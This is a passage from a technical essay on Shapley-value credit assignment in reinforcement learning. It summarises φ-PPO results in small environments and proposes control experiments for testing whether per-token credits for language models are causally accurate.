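The related claim that the credits preserve the optimal policy holds only if the baseline is fixed. If the baseline changes along with the policy, each policy is compared with itself, so the expected total credit is zero for every policy. With a fixed baseline, the total credit differs from the original outcome by an amount whose average doesn't depend on the policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

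### Estimating the credits

A run of $T$ actions has $2^T$ coalitions. Li and colleagues sample $M$ of them, rerun each one, and weight each rerun according to how likely they were to sample it. Every rerun helps estimate all $T$ credits, so they simulate about $TM$ steps instead of the $T^2M$ needed to estimate each credit separately. They mostly choose very small or very large coalitions, which have the largest weights in the Shapley formula.

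The experiments often use a single coalition per run. For a run of 100 actions, the weights are then typically about 3 in magnitude. If replacing actions changes the outcome by about 1, each credit estimate is off by around 3, far more than the size of most credits. The errors average out over many runs, and pairing each coalition with its complement, as the improved version of KernelSHAP does, can reduce them.

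They can also replace the later part of a rerun with a value network's prediction. This reduces noise but brings back the network's errors, and the listed settings don't use it.

For text, sampling coalitions would be unnecessary under the assumption of the derivation above, because the $2^T$ coalitions have only $T$ different values, plus zero for the coalition that replaces nothing. A developer could estimate success from each prefix and put the results straight into the formula, but those estimates would already give the undivided step advantages.

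### Results in small environments

Li and colleagues used no language models in their experiments. Their algorithm, φ-PPO, combines the credits with prioritised trajectory replay, which trains more often on stored runs that contain actions with large credits.

The Fork environment has 100 steps, of which only the first affects the final reward, and every reward includes random noise. With noise of standard deviation 10, φ-PPO found the optimal policy in all of its runs, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, found it in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. φ-PPO needed about a quarter as many episodes as PPO but simulated twice as many steps in each, so it simulated about half as many steps overall.

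In SkillLuck, also 100 steps long, the first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the right final action earns 1 and the wrong one earns nothing. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines the reward. Without noise, several of the ten other methods matched or beat φ-PPO. With noise of standard deviation 3, φ-PPO outperformed all ten, and REINFORCE and PPO both failed. φ-PPO also learned fastest in its successful runs. The results cover 50 runs per setting.

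In Combinatorial Lock, the agent must choose the correct action at each of 5 to 25 steps. At any step, it can instead take a shortcut that ends the episode for about half the reward. With 25 steps, random choices would find the full path about once in 34 million attempts, so every method started with one stored example of success.

φ-PPO was the only method that still worked beyond 10 steps, and all the others had collapsed by 15. It needed both of its components: the credits without the replay did not scale, and neither did PPO with the replay. Its performance also fell on the longest chains, because a rerun with several random changes almost never completes the path.

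In the lock experiments, φ-PPO used 16 reruns per episode, so each episode took up to 17 times as much simulation as with the other methods. Li and colleagues acknowledge that φ-PPO needed fewer episodes but had no advantage in total simulation. More episodes might have helped the other methods, though many had probably settled on the shortcut.

The last environment, DoorKey, tested the credits without training. An agent in a small grid collects a key, opens a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps. The credits came from 4,096 coalitions, and the table shows how they changed with the baseline policy.

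| Baseline | Credit before the door opens | Credit after the door opens |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Nearly equal for every step | Slightly smaller |
| Shortest path, ignoring walls | Nonzero for collecting the key, opening the door and moving in the first room | About zero |

Both rows describe the same run. The second baseline can already walk to the goal, so the steps after the door add nothing to it. The credits depend on what the agent would otherwise have done, so "the cause" of a success is undefined until someone specifies that alternative. In the maths example, the key idea would get no credit against a baseline that always finds it.

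In SkillLuck the intermediate actions don't affect the path, so a rerun that changes one of them can rejoin the original run at the next step, and the action gets no credit for what happens later. A text response has no points where a rerun can rejoin the original. The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation, but text generation nearly meets this requirement.

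### What faster training can show

Better training results are weak evidence that credits are causally accurate, because a policy can improve with quite inaccurate credits if its average update points roughly in the right direction. The average credits derived above are 0.4, 0.15 and 0.033, while the correct ones are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so the last is too small by a factor of three. Yet if the three segments affect separate parameters equally strongly, the updates from the two sets of credits have a cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means the same direction.

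Some methods assign credit without measuring influence. Zhang describes CARL, which updates an agent only at steps where the policy was uncertain. CARL matched its full-update baseline with 72% fewer gradient updates. But uncertainty about an action isn't the same as influence, since a policy can be uncertain which of two equally good search terms to use.

Accurate credit can also bring little or no benefit. In the noiseless version of SkillLuck, other methods did at least as well as φ-PPO, even though its credits were designed for this kind of problem. In Combinatorial Lock, the credits alone were not enough.

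Chance could also explain many reported gains. Zhang found repeated training runs in only one of 15 papers on reasoning and nine of 27 on agents. SCAR does better than most, with five seeds per task.

### Controls with wrong credit

A developer could learn more by training on deliberately wrong credits. The Shapley values for "I like apples" are 0.317, 0.617 and 1.167, and the developer could use them to construct the following controls.

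| Control | Example credits | What a tie with the real credits would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled within the response | 1.167, 0.317, 0.617 | It doesn't matter which token gets which credit |
| Mirrored around the average | 1.083, 0.783, 0.233 | Even reversing the ranking does no harm |
| Taken from another response of the same length and rescaled | 0.4, 0.5, 1.2 | Only the typical pattern by position matters |

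All three keep the response's total reward at 2.1. Each token gets an average of 0.7 over many shuffles, the same as it would get from an even spread. The even spread that SCAR beat is therefore the shuffled control without the noise.

SCAR could have beaten an even spread of credit without identifying the right words. Its credits might be larger near the end of most responses, and this pattern alone could help training. One test is to train the policy with credits borrowed from other responses, which would keep the pattern but remove everything specific to the text. If the borrowed credits worked as well as SCAR's own, the Shapley calculation for each response would be unnecessary.

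The most direct test, which needs no training, is to compute Shapley or LIME credits for a set of finished responses, estimate the step advantages of the same segments with rollouts, and correlate the two. With 200 responses of ten sentences each and 100 completions per prefix, this would take about 200,000 completions. The same test works for a reward model, using the average score of the completions in place of the success rate. The correlation test that Nath and colleagues ran for OSPO isn't a substitute, because the policy generates no new text in it.

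Such a test has to allow for noise in the rollouts. If true step advantages vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 and each estimate has an error of 0.18, as with ten completions per prefix in the maths example, even perfect credits would correlate with the estimates at only about 0.74. With a hundred completions, the limit rises to about 0.96. Repeating the rollouts and correlating the two sets of estimates would show the actual limit, much as Matteson did by running identical continuations twice.
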